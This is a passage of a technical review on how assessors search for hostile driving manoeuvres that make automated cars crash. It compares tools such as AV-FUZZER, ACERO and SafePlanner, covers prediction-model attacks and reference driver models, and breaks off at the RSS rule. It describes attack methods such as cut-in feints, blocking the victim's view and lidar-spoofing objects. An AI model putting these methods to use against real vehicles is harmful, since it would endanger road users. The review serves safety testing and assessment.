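| Discrepancy (lower is better) | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Dispersion (lower is better) | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
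| Risk (higher is better) | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.233 | 0.402 |
| Divergence from normal driving (lower is better) | 1.067 | 0.883 | 0.087 | 0.009 |

On the multi-lane road, reinforcement learning found about 31% more counter-examples per run than cross-entropy search. But its runs took over three times as long, so cross-entropy search found 2.5 times as many per hour. In the single lane, cross-entropy search found more both per run and per hour. The reinforcement learning results there also varied widely between repeats, with an average of 104 and a standard deviation of 49.

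Discrepancy and dispersion both measure how well the counter-examples cover the possible kinds of crash, which depend on features such as which cars collided and how often the attacker accelerated hard. Discrepancy is high when the counter-examples bunch together, and dispersion is high when they leave a large region empty. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on both measures on the single-lane road. On the multi-lane road, it left smaller empty regions but bunched its results more.

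The risk score combines the distance between the colliding cars, their braking and their speed. On the multi-lane road, reinforcement learning scored 0.402 against 0.233, a difference much larger than the variation between repeats. This is the strongest result in its favour, because a smaller number of dangerous crashes can be more useful to an assessor than a larger number of light contacts.

Chang and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning finds more realistic counter-examples, measuring realism by the divergence between the attacker's behaviour and a normal driver's. The evidence for this is weak, because in both settings the difference between the methods is smaller than either method's standard deviation. The multi-lane learning score averages 0.009, with a standard deviation of 0.171 over four repeats. Some of those scores must have been negative, which is impossible for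 a true divergence of this kind.

### Choosing a method, a budget and which crashes to keep

For a line of cars in one lane, Bayesian optimisation is a sensible start when about 100 runs are available per configuration. Cross-entropy search becomes more attractive as more runs become feasible. It succeeded in 53% of Chang and colleagues' single-lane runs, with 1,000 runs per search, and in at most 23% of the *D4* and *D4+* runs, with 100 per search. The set-ups differed, but the results are consistent with 100 runs being too few. Reinforcement learning is worth the effort mainly when the attacker can steer or has to react.

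In *Computationally Efficient Safety Falsification of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues build branching trees of possible motions for the car in front until the ACC car hits it from behind. Searching backwards from unsafe states greatly reduced the computing time. These crashes do not meet the two-part goal because the follower hits the lead car, but the method can quickly show whether an ACC system keeps a safe distance.

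A scripted manoeuvre is a useful baseline for a search, because a search that does no better adds little. In *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)*, Ukkusuri, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) scripted the lead car in a line of six to speed up and slow down repeatedly. The followers braked abruptly and bunched together, and in a larger simulation with 100 background vehicles, fewer cars reached their destinations. They report no crash counts, so the test shows a disturbance to traffic but not a successful attack.

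Finding no crash means more when the search has made more runs. If 1% of the manoeuvres available to the attacker cause a crash, 100 runs chosen at random will miss all of them 37% of the time, and 300 will miss them all 5% of the time. A guided search has no such simple figure, because each run depends on the ones before. Making some of the runs random gives the assessor a result that is easy to interpret, and repeating the guided search from different starting points shows how much it depends on luck.

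Search budgets should be given in hours as well as runs, and should include any training. Software changes can fit more simulation into the same hours. Chang and colleagues started the simulator once instead of for every run, which increased simulation steps per second by 83% on a small map but by only 6% on their largest.

A large crash count can come from one weakness. Once Bayesian optimisation finds a manoeuvre that causes a crash, it tends to try close variations, and each further crash adds to the count. The 1,840 crashes in *D4+* therefore reflect fewer than 1,840 separate faults. The number of runs before the first crash and the share of repeated searches that find any crash give a fairer comparison between methods.

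A method that finds fewer crashes may still find a new kind of attack. In the *D4* patterns, cross-entropy search found the fewest crashes of any combination, but it was the only method that produced an intermittent attack that accelerated away before braking. The free attacker later relied on much the same sequence. An assessor who kept only the highest-scoring runs from the most productive method could have missed it.

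It makes sense to group crashes by the shape of the manoeuvre, the pair of cars that collided and each car's controller mode. From each group, the assessor can keep the mildest manoeuvre and the most severe impact, with the settings needed to replay them. Near misses are worth keeping too, since a small change in road surface or following distance may turn one into a crash.

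## Testing complete driving software against hostile manoeuvres

In a line of cars using adaptive cruise control (ACC), an attacker can influence little except the speed of the cars behind. Complete driving software also recognises objects, predicts where they will go and plans a path around them, which gives the attacker more to exploit. The attacker can cut in, hide an obstacle from the victim vehicle, or begin a lane change and then abandon it. Any resulting crash is also harder to interpret, because the collision alone does not show which part of the software failed.

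### A genetic search without limits on the attacker

The 2020 tool *AV-FUZZER* tested version 3.5 of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate solutions, combines and alters the better ones, and gradually drops the rest. Here a candidate is a list of instructions for the cars around Apollo's, such as changing lane or aiming for a certain speed. The program simulates each candidate and calculates, four times a second:

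δ = free distance − stopping distance

The free distance is how far Apollo's car could travel without hitting anything, and the stopping distance is how far it would travel under the hardest braking that is still comfortable. If the car has 30 metres free and needs 22 to stop, δ is the difference, 8 metres. If something then blocks the road 15 metres ahead, δ falls to −7. The lowest δ during a run is the candidate's score, and the search looks for low scores.

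The program creates new candidates by swapping cars between two existing ones or changing a single instruction at random. When it finds a near miss, it pauses to try close variations. When the scores stop improving, it starts again with candidates as different as possible from those it has tried.

In 20 hours of simulation, divided between a motorway and a city street, the search found 13 crashes. A search using reinforcement learning found five in the same time, and random instructions produced one. The researchers sorted the 13 crashes into five types.

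| What the other cars did | How Apollo failed |
|---|---|
| One car overtook, cut in close and slowed down | It did not predict the cut-in and ran into the car |
| Two slow cars sped up while Apollo was overtaking them | It kept to its original path between two lanes and hit the second car |
| One car drifted slowly into Apollo's lane | It predicted the car's path wrongly, or planned to overtake across a correctly predicted path |
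| The car ahead ran into a stationary car and stopped dead | It began braking 7.3 metres away but needed at least 8.75 metres to stop |
| One car merged towards another until they were side by side | It registered the two as a single car in the next lane and hit the one in its own lane |

Another 180 hours of searching produced 46 more crashes but no new type. The search had probably found all the types it could with these two roads and this set of instructions, though other roads or finer control of the cars might well have exposed more faults.

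*AV-FUZZER* does not require the surrounding cars to stay safe, and in all five types of crash Apollo hit a car that the search program was controlling. Most of these crashes would therefore not meet the two-part goal, in which the attacker causes a crash and escapes it. The second and fifth types are exceptions, because an attacker driving only one of the two cars could have escaped while Apollo hit the other. An assessor who already has results from a search without this safety requirement can look for such cases before starting a new search.

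### How ACERO builds a manoeuvre

ACERO controls the attacker's throttle, brake and steering directly, within the seven limits described earlier. It builds a manoeuvre one command at a time.

1. ACERO chooses one safety requirement to test, sets up a suitable road, and places the attacker and victim at random positions and speeds.
2. It divides the area that the attacker could reach next into a grid and picks a random point in each square. Each point corresponds to a candidate command.
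3. It simulates a candidate command and discards it if the attacker breaks a limit. Otherwise it records the victim's robustness value and the distance between the two vehicles. It then rewinds the simulation and tries the next candidate.
4. It keeps the command that gives the lowest robustness value, which in ACERO measures the victim's safety. If several commands tie, it keeps the one that leaves the attacker closest to the victim.
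5. It notes how the attacker has moved relative to the victim, and in the next round it tries only squares in that direction.
6. It stops when the victim violates the requirement. If it reaches the maximum number of commands first, it starts again from new positions.

Suppose the victim needs 2 seconds to stop, and three candidate commands would lower its time to collision (TTC) to 3.4, 2.9 and 2.6 seconds. Their robustness values are 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6. If the third command would take the attacker too close to another car, ACERO discards it and keeps the second.

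ACERO cannot undo a command just by moving the cars back, because the driving software would still hold camera images recorded during that command. It therefore restarts the scene and replays every earlier command before each new trial, which is the part of testing that takes the most computing time.

Guided runs on openpilot took 251 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent building the trajectory. When Song and colleagues turned off the guidance and accepted any command within the limits, building a trajectory took about 4 seconds, plus 8 seconds to set up the scene. About 20 unguided runs would fit into the time of one guided run.

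In comparable scenes across both driving systems, guided search succeeded in 5.1% of runs and unguided search in either 1.4% or 2.3%, as Song and colleagues give conflicting figures. If the rates are similar for openpilot alone, unguided search would have found more violations per hour there with either figure. Autoware takes more than five minutes to start, so turning off guidance would save only about 40% of the time, and guidance is probably worth the extra time.

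The most successful attacks in *D4+* began by opening a gap, which briefly makes the victim safer. ACERO would normally reject that first step because it always chooses the command that looks best at the moment. An assessor can partly make up for this by also running a search that scores whole trajectories, such as Bayesian optimisation.

### What ACERO found

Song and colleagues tested each of the seven requirements 500 times in simple scenes and 500 times in busy ones, which had extra traffic and varied weather. The 7,000 runs produced 341 violations, 219 by openpilot and 122 by Autoware.

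| Software and requirement | Violations in simple scenes | Violations in busy scenes | Clusters of similar manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot: stay in lane | 63 | 38 | 5 |
| openpilot: follow the car ahead safely | 40 | 78 | 8 |
| Autoware: stay out of forbidden areas | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoware: respond to static obstacles | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Autoware: respond to cut-ins and lane changes | 42 | 15 | 4 |
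| Autoware: respond to oncoming vehicles | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Autoware: respond to pedestrians, cyclists and other moving objects | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 179 | 162 | 28 |

Openpilot violated its requirements in 11% of runs and Autoware in 2.4%. The lower rate does not mean Autoware is safer, because the two systems were tested against different requirements. Autoware never entered a forbidden area because it fixes its route before setting off and changes it only for a new destination.

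Song and colleagues report that the victim hit a vehicle in 57.8% of the violations, a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5%, and a static object in 7%. Their detailed counts give 59.5% for vehicles and 5.3% for static objects, because six crashes in the static-obstacle test are listed there as collisions with vehicles. One of the obstacles in that test was a parked police car, which may explain the discrepancy.

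The other 91 violations were all lane departures by openpilot, and none caused a collision. Every violation of the remaining requirements ended in a crash, but none of the simulated cars had automatic emergency braking (AEB), which might have prevented some of the crashes.

The total number of violations fell by about 9% in the busy scenes. Song and colleagues attribute this to other traffic getting in the attacker's way, but violations almost doubled in the car-following test and fell by nearly two-thirds in the cut-in test. The weather also differed between the two sets of scenes, so the figures don't show the effect of traffic alone.

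The attacker's size and starting position also mattered. In the simple scenes, the attacker was a truck in 33 of the 40 car-following violations and in all 17 involving pedestrians and cyclists, which is consistent with a large vehicle blocking the view. Smaller vehicles caused most of the violations of these two requirements in the busy scenes, so testing only with trucks would be a mistake. In 30 of the 42 cut-in violations in simple scenes, the attacker started between 12 and 17 metres from the victim. Attackers that started much closer tended to hit the victim, and those that started much farther away had little effect on it.

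ACERO groups the successful manoeuvres by the shape of the attacker's path, measured from the victim's starting position. If one path is shorter than another, ACERO slides it along the longer one to find the best match. It puts paths that differ by less than a threshold in the same cluster. This produced 13 clusters for openpilot and 15 for Autoware. The number depends on the threshold, which Song and colleagues set separately for each requirement. They also count clusters from simple and busy scenes separately, so a manoeuvre that worked in both could be counted twice.

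### Finding the cause of a crash

Four of the researchers read the driving logs by hand and assigned each cluster a cause. They attributed 13 clusters to a blocked view, 10 to perception errors and five to planning errors. All five planning errors were in Autoware.

A **blocked view** means that the software detected an obstacle only about a second before the crash, or not at all, because another vehicle hid it. Song and colleagues also describe a case in which the attacker hid a bend in the road instead of an obstacle. The attacker drove in front of an openpilot car, slowed down, then sped up and turned off to the right. This blocked the camera's view for about a second, and openpilot failed to recognise the bend. The car went straight on, mounted the pavement and hit a concrete wall. A human driver would probably have seen the bend beforehand and remembered it, but openpilot uses only a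 limited number of past camera images.

In a **perception error**, the sensors have a clear view but the software misidentifies an object, loses track of it or predicts its path wrongly. The crash into the parked police car is an example. The attacker began to cut in front of an Autoware car, then steered back and passed the police car. Autoware had correctly detected both vehicles and predicted that the attacker would turn right. As the attacker passed the police car, the software transferred that prediction to the police car. Autoware did not brake because it predicted that the police car would turn out of the way.

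A **planning error** occurs when the software has correct information but chooses a path that leads to a crash. In one case, Autoware did not respond when the vehicle in front braked hard. Its planner only looks for obstacles that call for slowing down if the deceleration_range setting is above zero, and the default is zero. When Song and colleagues changed it to 3 and repeated the attack, the car slowed and avoided the crash. They attribute three of the five planning clusters to incorrect settings.

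The causes are not always easy to tell apart. In another attack on openpilot, sunlight reflected off a wet road and left bright white patches in the camera image. The attacker cut in across one of these patches and seemed to appear suddenly, and the openpilot car swerved into the motorway barrier. No vehicle had blocked the camera, but the software could not have detected the attacker any earlier from that image. The attack worked only on a wet, reflective road with the sun overhead, so the assessor should record the lighting and road surface.

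An assessor can usually separate the causes by comparing the software's logs with the simulator's record of what really happened.

| What to compare | Blocked view | Perception error | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of sight from sensors to obstacle | Blocked until shortly before the crash | Clear | Clear |
| The software's list of objects | Obstacle missing or very late | Sometimes wrong, with an object lost, merged with another or mislabelled | Correct |
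| Predicted and actual paths | No prediction until late | Often different | Close match |
| Planned path and braking | Reasonable for the listed objects | Reasonable for the wrong information | Unsafe despite correct information |
| Rerun to confirm the cause | Add a camera or move the existing one | Give the planner the true positions and corrected predictions | Change the suspected setting or rule |

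Crashes involving similar manoeuvres can have different causes. In one of the *AV-FUZZER* tests, a slow car drifted into Apollo's lane and Apollo crashed after a wrong prediction, having estimated the car's speed as zero when it was 4.56 m/s. In another crash of the same type, Apollo predicted the car's path correctly but planned to overtake across it. A clustering program would probably group these crashes together, so the assessor should check the logs of several crashes from each cluster.

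### A 2026 test of Apollo's planner

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) chose their tests by studying the code of Apollo 7.0's planner. The planner assigns every traffic situation to one of 14 categories, such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign, each with its own rules. The researchers identified 80 possible transitions between categories and tested 30 of them in combination with 32 types of behaviour by one other car, including cutting in from either side. A genetic search then varied that car's position, speed and manoeuvre.

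The 20,635 tests produced 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. They patched four of the causes and left the others, some of which would need new features or changes to the path-planning algorithms.

Few of the 520 cases were necessarily crashes. The program also counted tests in which the car stood still for too long or failed to complete its journey or an emergency stop. Only four of the 15 causes could lead to a collision. They account for 113 cases, 91 of which belong to two causes that include both collisions and standstills. Kim and colleagues also did not require the other car to avoid being hit, so their results are evidence of weaknesses in the planner but not of successful attacks.

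Kim and colleagues diagnosed the 520 cases using messages that Apollo's modules send to one another. These record whether the planner was borrowing the next lane or edging around an object, whether it had recalculated its route, and why it had stopped. The team reduced the cases to 156 distinct combinations of these details, then examined those by hand to find the 15 causes. Grouping cases by what the victim's software did gives a developer a better starting point than grouping them by the attacker's path, as ACERO does.

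In one case, Apollo crashed into a stopped car because the part of its planner that smooths the path for comfort prevented full braking. The crash could easily have been mistaken for a perception error, because Apollo reliably detected the car only from about 20 metres away. But it needed only about 6.5 metres to stop at its maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². Before blaming late detection, an assessor should calculate whether the vehicle under test still had room to stop.

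Another fault had little to do with traffic. Apollo changes lanes only if the centres of the two lanes are close enough together. On this map the limit was 3.8 metres and the measured distance was 3.88 metres, so Apollo did not change lanes, missed its turn and gave the driver no warning. It would probably do the same on an empty road, which an assessor could check with a comparison run.

In a third fault, Apollo recalculated its route after a failed lane change near a stop sign, when the front of the car had already crossed the stop line. The software no longer classified the situation as a stop sign, so it never removed the virtual wall it had created to make the car stop, and the car stayed where it was. A driver might be able to strand the car in traffic by blocking the lane change at the right moment, though Kim and colleagues did not set out to test this.

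In nine hours, their full method found about ten distinct faults, while a purely random search found four. When they removed either the planned starting scenarios or the genetic search, the method found about seven, so choosing the starting scenarios carefully helped about as much as the genetic search.

### Making the victim expect a lane change

Cars in neighbouring lanes often come close to one another without danger, so driving software has to predict which will change lane. A prediction model uses another car's positions over the last few seconds to estimate where it will be over the next few. An attacker can exploit this by appearing to start a manoeuvre they do not intend to complete.

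A small sideways movement can be enough to make the victim's car brake. Suppose the attacker's car, with 0.85 metres free on each side as in the earlier lane example, drifts 0.3 metres sideways in half a second, or 0.6 m/s. If the victim's software projects that drift forward three seconds, it predicts another 1.8 metres of sideways movement, which would take the attacker's car well into the next lane. The attacker can straighten up immediately, but the victim's car may already be braking.

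Real prediction models are neural networks that do more than extend a vehicle's latest movement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested three of them on recorded traffic in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They shifted one car's recorded positions by up to a metre, searching for the shifts that caused the largest prediction errors while keeping the car's speed and acceleration within limits taken from the rest of the data.

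The attacks raised the average prediction error by 167%. In 62% of them, the prediction moved more than 1.85 metres, or half a lane, in the direction the attacker wanted. With shifts limited to 0.2 metres, the attacks still raised the error by 86% in one set of city recordings. Sustained attacks were less effective in the same recordings, where attacking a single prediction raised the error by 239% and attacking every prediction over three seconds raised it by 142%.

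A search that used only the model's predictions did about as well as one with full access to the model, so the attacker did not need to know how it worked inside. Attacks designed for one model also increased the prediction error of another about 90% of the time, although the effect was usually weaker. This is consistent with ACERO, where no single trajectory crashed both openpilot and Autoware, because raising a prediction error is much easier than causing a crash.

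Zhang and colleagues also examined how a planner would respond. In one recording, a car drove beside the victim and stayed in its lane. When the researchers shifted the car's positions by no more than half a metre, the model predicted that the car would cross the victim's path. Under Apollo's planning rules, the victim would then try to brake at 12 m/s², which is more than a car can normally achieve on a dry road. The resulting emergency stop would endanger traffic behind. The researchers reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

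### Which of these trajectories could someone drive?

Most of this work alters recorded positions on a computer, and a real car may be unable to follow the altered path. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues found that between 9% and 14% of the trajectories generated by Zhang and colleagues' search method required impossibly sharp turns. They attribute this to the method's acceleration limits, which came from the recorded data. In one widely used dataset, the highest recorded acceleration was over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage.

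When Cao and colleagues gave the same method realistic limits, the attack had almost no effect. For one prediction model, the average error rose only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres. They then changed the attacker's acceleration and steering instead of its positions, and calculated the resulting path with a mathematical model of a car. This kept the path drivable and raised the error to 3.39 metres.

They also connected the prediction models to two planners and simulated 150 scenes. One planner followed fixed rules, and the other repeatedly searched for the best short-term plan.

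| Planner and how often it updated its plan | Scenes with a collision | Scenes in which the victim left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, one plan for six seconds | 26 | Not applicable |
| Fixed rules, new plan every half second | 12 | Not applicable |
| Optimising, one plan for six seconds | 10 | 43 |
| Optimising, new plan every half second | 7 | 23 |

Frequent planning limits the damage because the victim can correct its course when the attacker doesn't do what the software predicted. Tests that measure only prediction error, or let the victim plan only once, therefore overstate the attack's danger.

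Even the lower collision counts may be too high, because the other cars in the simulation repeated their recorded movements whatever the victim did. A car behind the victim would not brake when the victim stopped. An assessor would need to simulate following traffic that reacts, and to count collisions in the same scenes without an attack.

A newer study suggests that attacks lose most of their effect when the hostile manoeuvre has to be drivable. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 16 people in a driving simulator turning left across the path of an oncoming automated car. They attacked the automated car's prediction of how the turning car would move.

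| Attack on the turning car's trajectory | Average prediction error | Average acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Changing its positions freely | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² |
| Changing its positions with the 2022 limits | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Changing its acceleration and steering | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| The same, while keeping it on course to complete the turn | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

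The last attack doubled the normal error, but a quarter of a metre is unlikely to change what the victim does. This model predicted only 1.2 seconds ahead, compared with six seconds in the tests by Cao and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a sideways drift has more time to grow into a large error over six seconds.

The accelerations also depend on how often a car's position is recorded. Moving one recorded position by a distance x changes the apparent acceleration at that point by 2x/t², where t is the time between recordings. With ten recordings a second, as in the data that Schumann and colleagues used, a shift of 10 centimetres changes the acceleration by 20 m/s². With two a second, as in some of the 2022 data, the same shift changes it by only 0.8 m/s². An impossible movement can therefore pass a check on sparse data. To avoid this, Cao and colleagues first reconstruct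 a detailed path between the recorded positions.

Schumann and colleagues also propose an attack that hides an impending collision. The attacker drives into the victim's path while the software predicts a safe turn. This could be worse than provoking unnecessary braking, because the victim may have no time to respond. But the attacker would also be in the crash, so the attack does not meet the two-part goal.

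Attackers can also mislead prediction by deceiving the sensors, without any hostile driving. In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues worked out where to place small objects, such as pieces of cardboard, around a parked car to distort the lidar measurements. The victim's software then registers the parked car as moving and predicts that it will pull out. The researchers reported a collision rate of 64% across 50 selected scenes, which fell to 26% on a prediction model they had not designed the attack for. These figures appear to count overlaps between the vehicles' predicted or planned paths, not actual crashes.

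The most useful evidence for assessing hostile driving comes from simulations in which the attacking car actually drives its trajectory and the victim keeps updating its plan. Results from altered recordings can suggest which movements to try, but an assessor should then have a simulated attacker perform them through steering, throttle and brake commands.

### Newer software and end-to-end models

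These tests used older software versions. Song and colleagues used openpilot 0.8.6 and Autoware 1.14, and even the 2026 planner study used Apollo 7.0. Specific faults, such as the default setting of zero, may no longer exist. The methods are easier to apply to newer versions, because ACERO scores a run using positions and speeds from the simulator and requires no knowledge of how the driving software works.

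Diagnosing failures may be harder in the end-to-end models that some developers now use, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands. Such a model may have no separate list of objects or predicted paths to compare with the simulator's record, so an assessor may be unable to tell a perception error from a planning error. None of these studies tested a fully end-to-end system.

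Reruns can still narrow down the cause. If the crash disappears when the attacker drives the same path in a much lower vehicle, a blocked view probably caused it. If it disappears when the attacker keeps the same distance but no longer drifts sideways, the model was probably responding to an apparent lane change. The assessor should repeat each version several times with slightly different starting positions, since a small change might prevent the crash for an unrelated reason. It also helps to ask the developer, before testing begins, whether the model can output its estimates of nearby objects and their paths, because adding those outputs later could require retraining the model and repeating the search.

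## Deciding whether a simulated crash is a defect

Finding the cause of a simulated crash does not settle whether the carmaker has something to fix. The cars may have been following more closely than any real system allows, or the attacker's timing may have been too exact for anyone to repeat. A careful human in the victim's seat might have crashed as well. An assessor can work through four questions:

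1. Could the set-up occur on a real road, between cars with their usual equipment?
2. Does the crash happen again when conditions change slightly?
3. Could a competent driver, or a better system, have avoided it?
4. Does the automatic system do worse than a human driver would?

This order saves effort because replaying a crash is pointless if the set-up could never occur, and a comparison with human drivers requires a crash that recurs when replayed.

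### Realistic following distances

The most vulnerable cars in the *D4* and *D4+* simulations followed 5 to 9 metres apart, which at 20 m/s is a time gap of 0.25 to 0.45 seconds. The shortest time gap in ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control (ACC), is 0.8 seconds, or 16 metres at the same speed. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues tested no following distance longer than 15 metres, so their crashes at 20 m/s provide little evidence about production cars that follow the standard.

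Rules for more automated cars require even longer gaps. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without constant supervision. Its original text, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, sets a minimum gap of 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h.

At lower speeds the simulated distances become realistic. At roughly 23 to 40 km/h, a car holding a gap of 0.8 seconds is 5 to 9 metres behind the car ahead, and Regulation 157 allows 6.7 metres at 20 km/h. A new search in slow, dense traffic, where following cars hold a time gap, would be a much fairer test of production ACC, though any crashes it found would probably be mild.

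An attacker can shorten the gap to the victim vehicle by cutting in, but has no such control over how closely the cars behind the victim follow. If those cars use adaptive cruise control, the assessor should measure the gap it keeps at each setting and at several speeds. If people are driving them, no standard limits how closely they follow, and a gap of one second or less is plausible.

### Would emergency braking have prevented the crash?

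The ACERO tests left out automatic emergency braking (AEB) because the simulators did not support it. Song and colleagues give three reasons why AEB would not have prevented every crash.

They argue that test protocols cover only forward collisions, so nobody can be sure that AEB would prevent a collision from the side. This is true of AEB designed only for the road ahead, but the argument applies to a minority of their crashes. Of the 250 collisions, 189 came from tests with a car ahead, a static obstacle or a car cutting in, which are close to the situations AEB is designed for. Some of the 189 would still have happened even with AEB, such as the one in which openpilot swerved into a motorway barrier.

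The claim that AEB often fails to detect pedestrians and cyclists, especially at night, rests on evidence from 2019 and 2021. More recent tests partly support it. NHTSA said in November 2026 that 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. But only 29 of the 250 collisions came from the test with pedestrians, cyclists and other moving objects.

The remaining reason, and the one that matters most for hostile driving, is that sudden braking may cause a crash behind the victim. ACERO did not test this, but the three-car calculation supports it.

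An assessor can test whether AEB would have prevented a simulated crash by running a simple version of it alongside the driving software, since AEB needs only a gap, a closing speed and a braking rule. The assessor could first give it the true positions from the simulator. If the car still crashes with this perfect information, real AEB would be unlikely to prevent the crash. If the car no longer crashes, the assessor can add sensor errors and a blocked view to find out how much of the benefit remains.

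In many of the crashes caused by a blocked view, the software detected the obstacle about one second before impact. One second's warning is enough for a car that brakes at 9 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay to avoid a stationary obstacle at speeds up to 12.6 m/s, or 45 km/h. AEB might prevent many of these crashes in towns if its own sensors detected the obstacle at least that early.

The simulated openpilot cars also had no supervising driver. A finding about such a system should include at least one run in which a driver takes over after a realistic delay.

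### Does the crash recur?

Song and colleagues replayed one successful attack from each of their 28 clusters in 14 weather conditions. On average, the openpilot attacks worked in 36.8% of them and the Autoware attacks in 22.9%.

Individual attacks varied widely around these averages. One openpilot attack worked in 10 of the 14 conditions, but four Autoware attacks worked in none, even though each had succeeded in the weather of its original run. No attack worked in all 14. A crash that needs one particular angle of sunlight may still reveal a real weakness in a camera system, but an attacker would have to wait for that sunlight to exploit it.

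A failed replay does not always mean that the victim drove well. The attacks succeeded in 21.4% of cases in rain and 29.1% in dry weather. (The counts for individual attacks average 29% across all weather, so at least one of those two rates must be slightly too low.) According to the driving logs, rain and low sun disturbed the attacker, which then hit other vehicles. The assessor should record separately whether the victim avoided the crash, the attacker crashed, or the attacker broke one of the limits on its driving.

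Song and colleagues then imitated a human driver's mistakes by changing each throttle, brake and steering command by a random amount of up to 5%. They replayed each of the 28 attacks ten times, and 73 of the 280 replays succeeded (25.38% against openpilot and 26.67% against Autoware).

Song and colleagues conclude that even an imprecise human could carry out these attacks. They may be right, but their test added only small errors. A brake command of 0.4 varied between 0.38 and 0.42, and few people control a pedal that accurately. The errors also did not affect the timing of the commands or the starting positions. A person who tried to repeat a fixed trajectory would probably succeed less often than one time in four. A skilled driver who watched the victim and adjusted might do better, but these replays cannot show that.

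An automated attacker could reproduce the commands almost exactly, so the 5% test probably understates its chances. But it couldn't choose the weather, the road surface or the victim's exact speed and position. To overcome differences in these conditions, it would need to react during the manoeuvre, like the adaptive test vehicles that Capito and colleagues designed.

Both kinds of attacker are more likely to cause a crash if they try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 26% chance of causing a crash, five attempts would cause at least one 78% of the time. In practice the attempts are not independent, because some manoeuvres work often and others hardly ever, so an attacker would gain most by finding a reliable manoeuvre in simulation.

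Ten replays are too few to dismiss a manoeuvre. One that succeeds 26% of the time will still fail ten times in a row in about 5% of cases. The assessor should begin with exact replays, since a simulator can give different results from identical commands, and then vary the following:

- the size and timing of the attacker's commands
- the starting gap and the speed of each car
- the friction of the road, the light and the weather
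- the victim's following distance and software version.

### Reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

Where Regulation 157 sets no specific requirement, an automated system must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The regulation describes two mathematical models of what such a driver could do in three situations: a car cuts in, a car leaves the lane and exposes a slower one, or a car ahead brakes. Both models simulate braking but not steering. If the model avoids a crash in simulation, the crash counts as preventable.

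*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how the competent and careful driver model responds to a cut-in. The modelled driver ignores another car until it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds. Deceleration reaches 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds.

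The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts where both cars will go and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

Suppose the victim is travelling at 25 m/s and the attacker moves into its lane at a steady 15 m/s, so the closing speed is 10 m/s. The competent and careful driver closes 11.5 metres of the gap while reacting and another 9.5 metres while braking to the attacker's speed, so this driver avoids the crash only if the gap was at least 21 metres when the attacker left the middle of its own lane. An automatic system with the same brakes and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds would need only 14.5 metres.

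If the gap were 18 metres, the reference driver model would hit the attacker at about 6.7 m/s, so the crash would count as unpreventable even though a quicker system could have prevented it. An assessor should report both facts, because a system may be no worse than the reference driver and still have room for improvement.

### How good are the reference drivers?

Olleja and colleagues tested the models on 38 real near-crashes from American roads, in which a slower car cut in and the driver behind braked in time. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and let a model take over.

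| Result | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Near-crashes in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, so the competent and careful driver model failed in one in eight of the cases that needed a response. The human drivers avoided every crash partly because the researchers chose only near-crashes, but this probably made little difference, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The drivers were unusually young, with two-thirds under 35, and there is no reason to think they were exceptionally careful.

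All three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly. The model reacts a fixed time after the other car crosses a fixed line, however urgent the situation is. A hostile driver is likely to cut in quickly, so under this model, crashes in the situations an attacker would create will tend not to count as defects.

The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite weakness. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. It may avoid a crash that no real driver could, because it had already slowed down for a small movement that a person would have ignored.

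That sensitivity also makes the Fuzzy Safety Model a poor test of whether braking was unnecessary. The competent and careful driver model would ignore the 0.3-metre feint from the earlier example because it is within the 0.375-metre limit, but the Fuzzy Safety Model might brake. An assessor who used only the Fuzzy Safety Model could conclude that a victim's needless braking was normal.

Running both driver models is best. The case for a defect is strong if both avoid the crash and weak if neither does. When they disagree, the assessor should report the disagreement and look at the timing of the braking before drawing a conclusion. The same caution applies to any single percentage of "avoidable" crashes, such as the 88.7% that Xiao and colleagues reported under their main reference driver.

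Regulation 157 also sets a direct requirement for cut-ins. In the original text, the system must avoid a collision if the TTC when the other car enters the lane is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed. This is the stopping condition for AEB with braking at 6 m/s² and a short delay. At a closing speed of 10 m/s the threshold is 1.18 seconds. The requirement applies only if the car that cuts in keeps its speed, so an attacker who brakes immediately afterwards creates a case outside it.

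### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. Its best-known rule gives the smallest safe distance behind another car:

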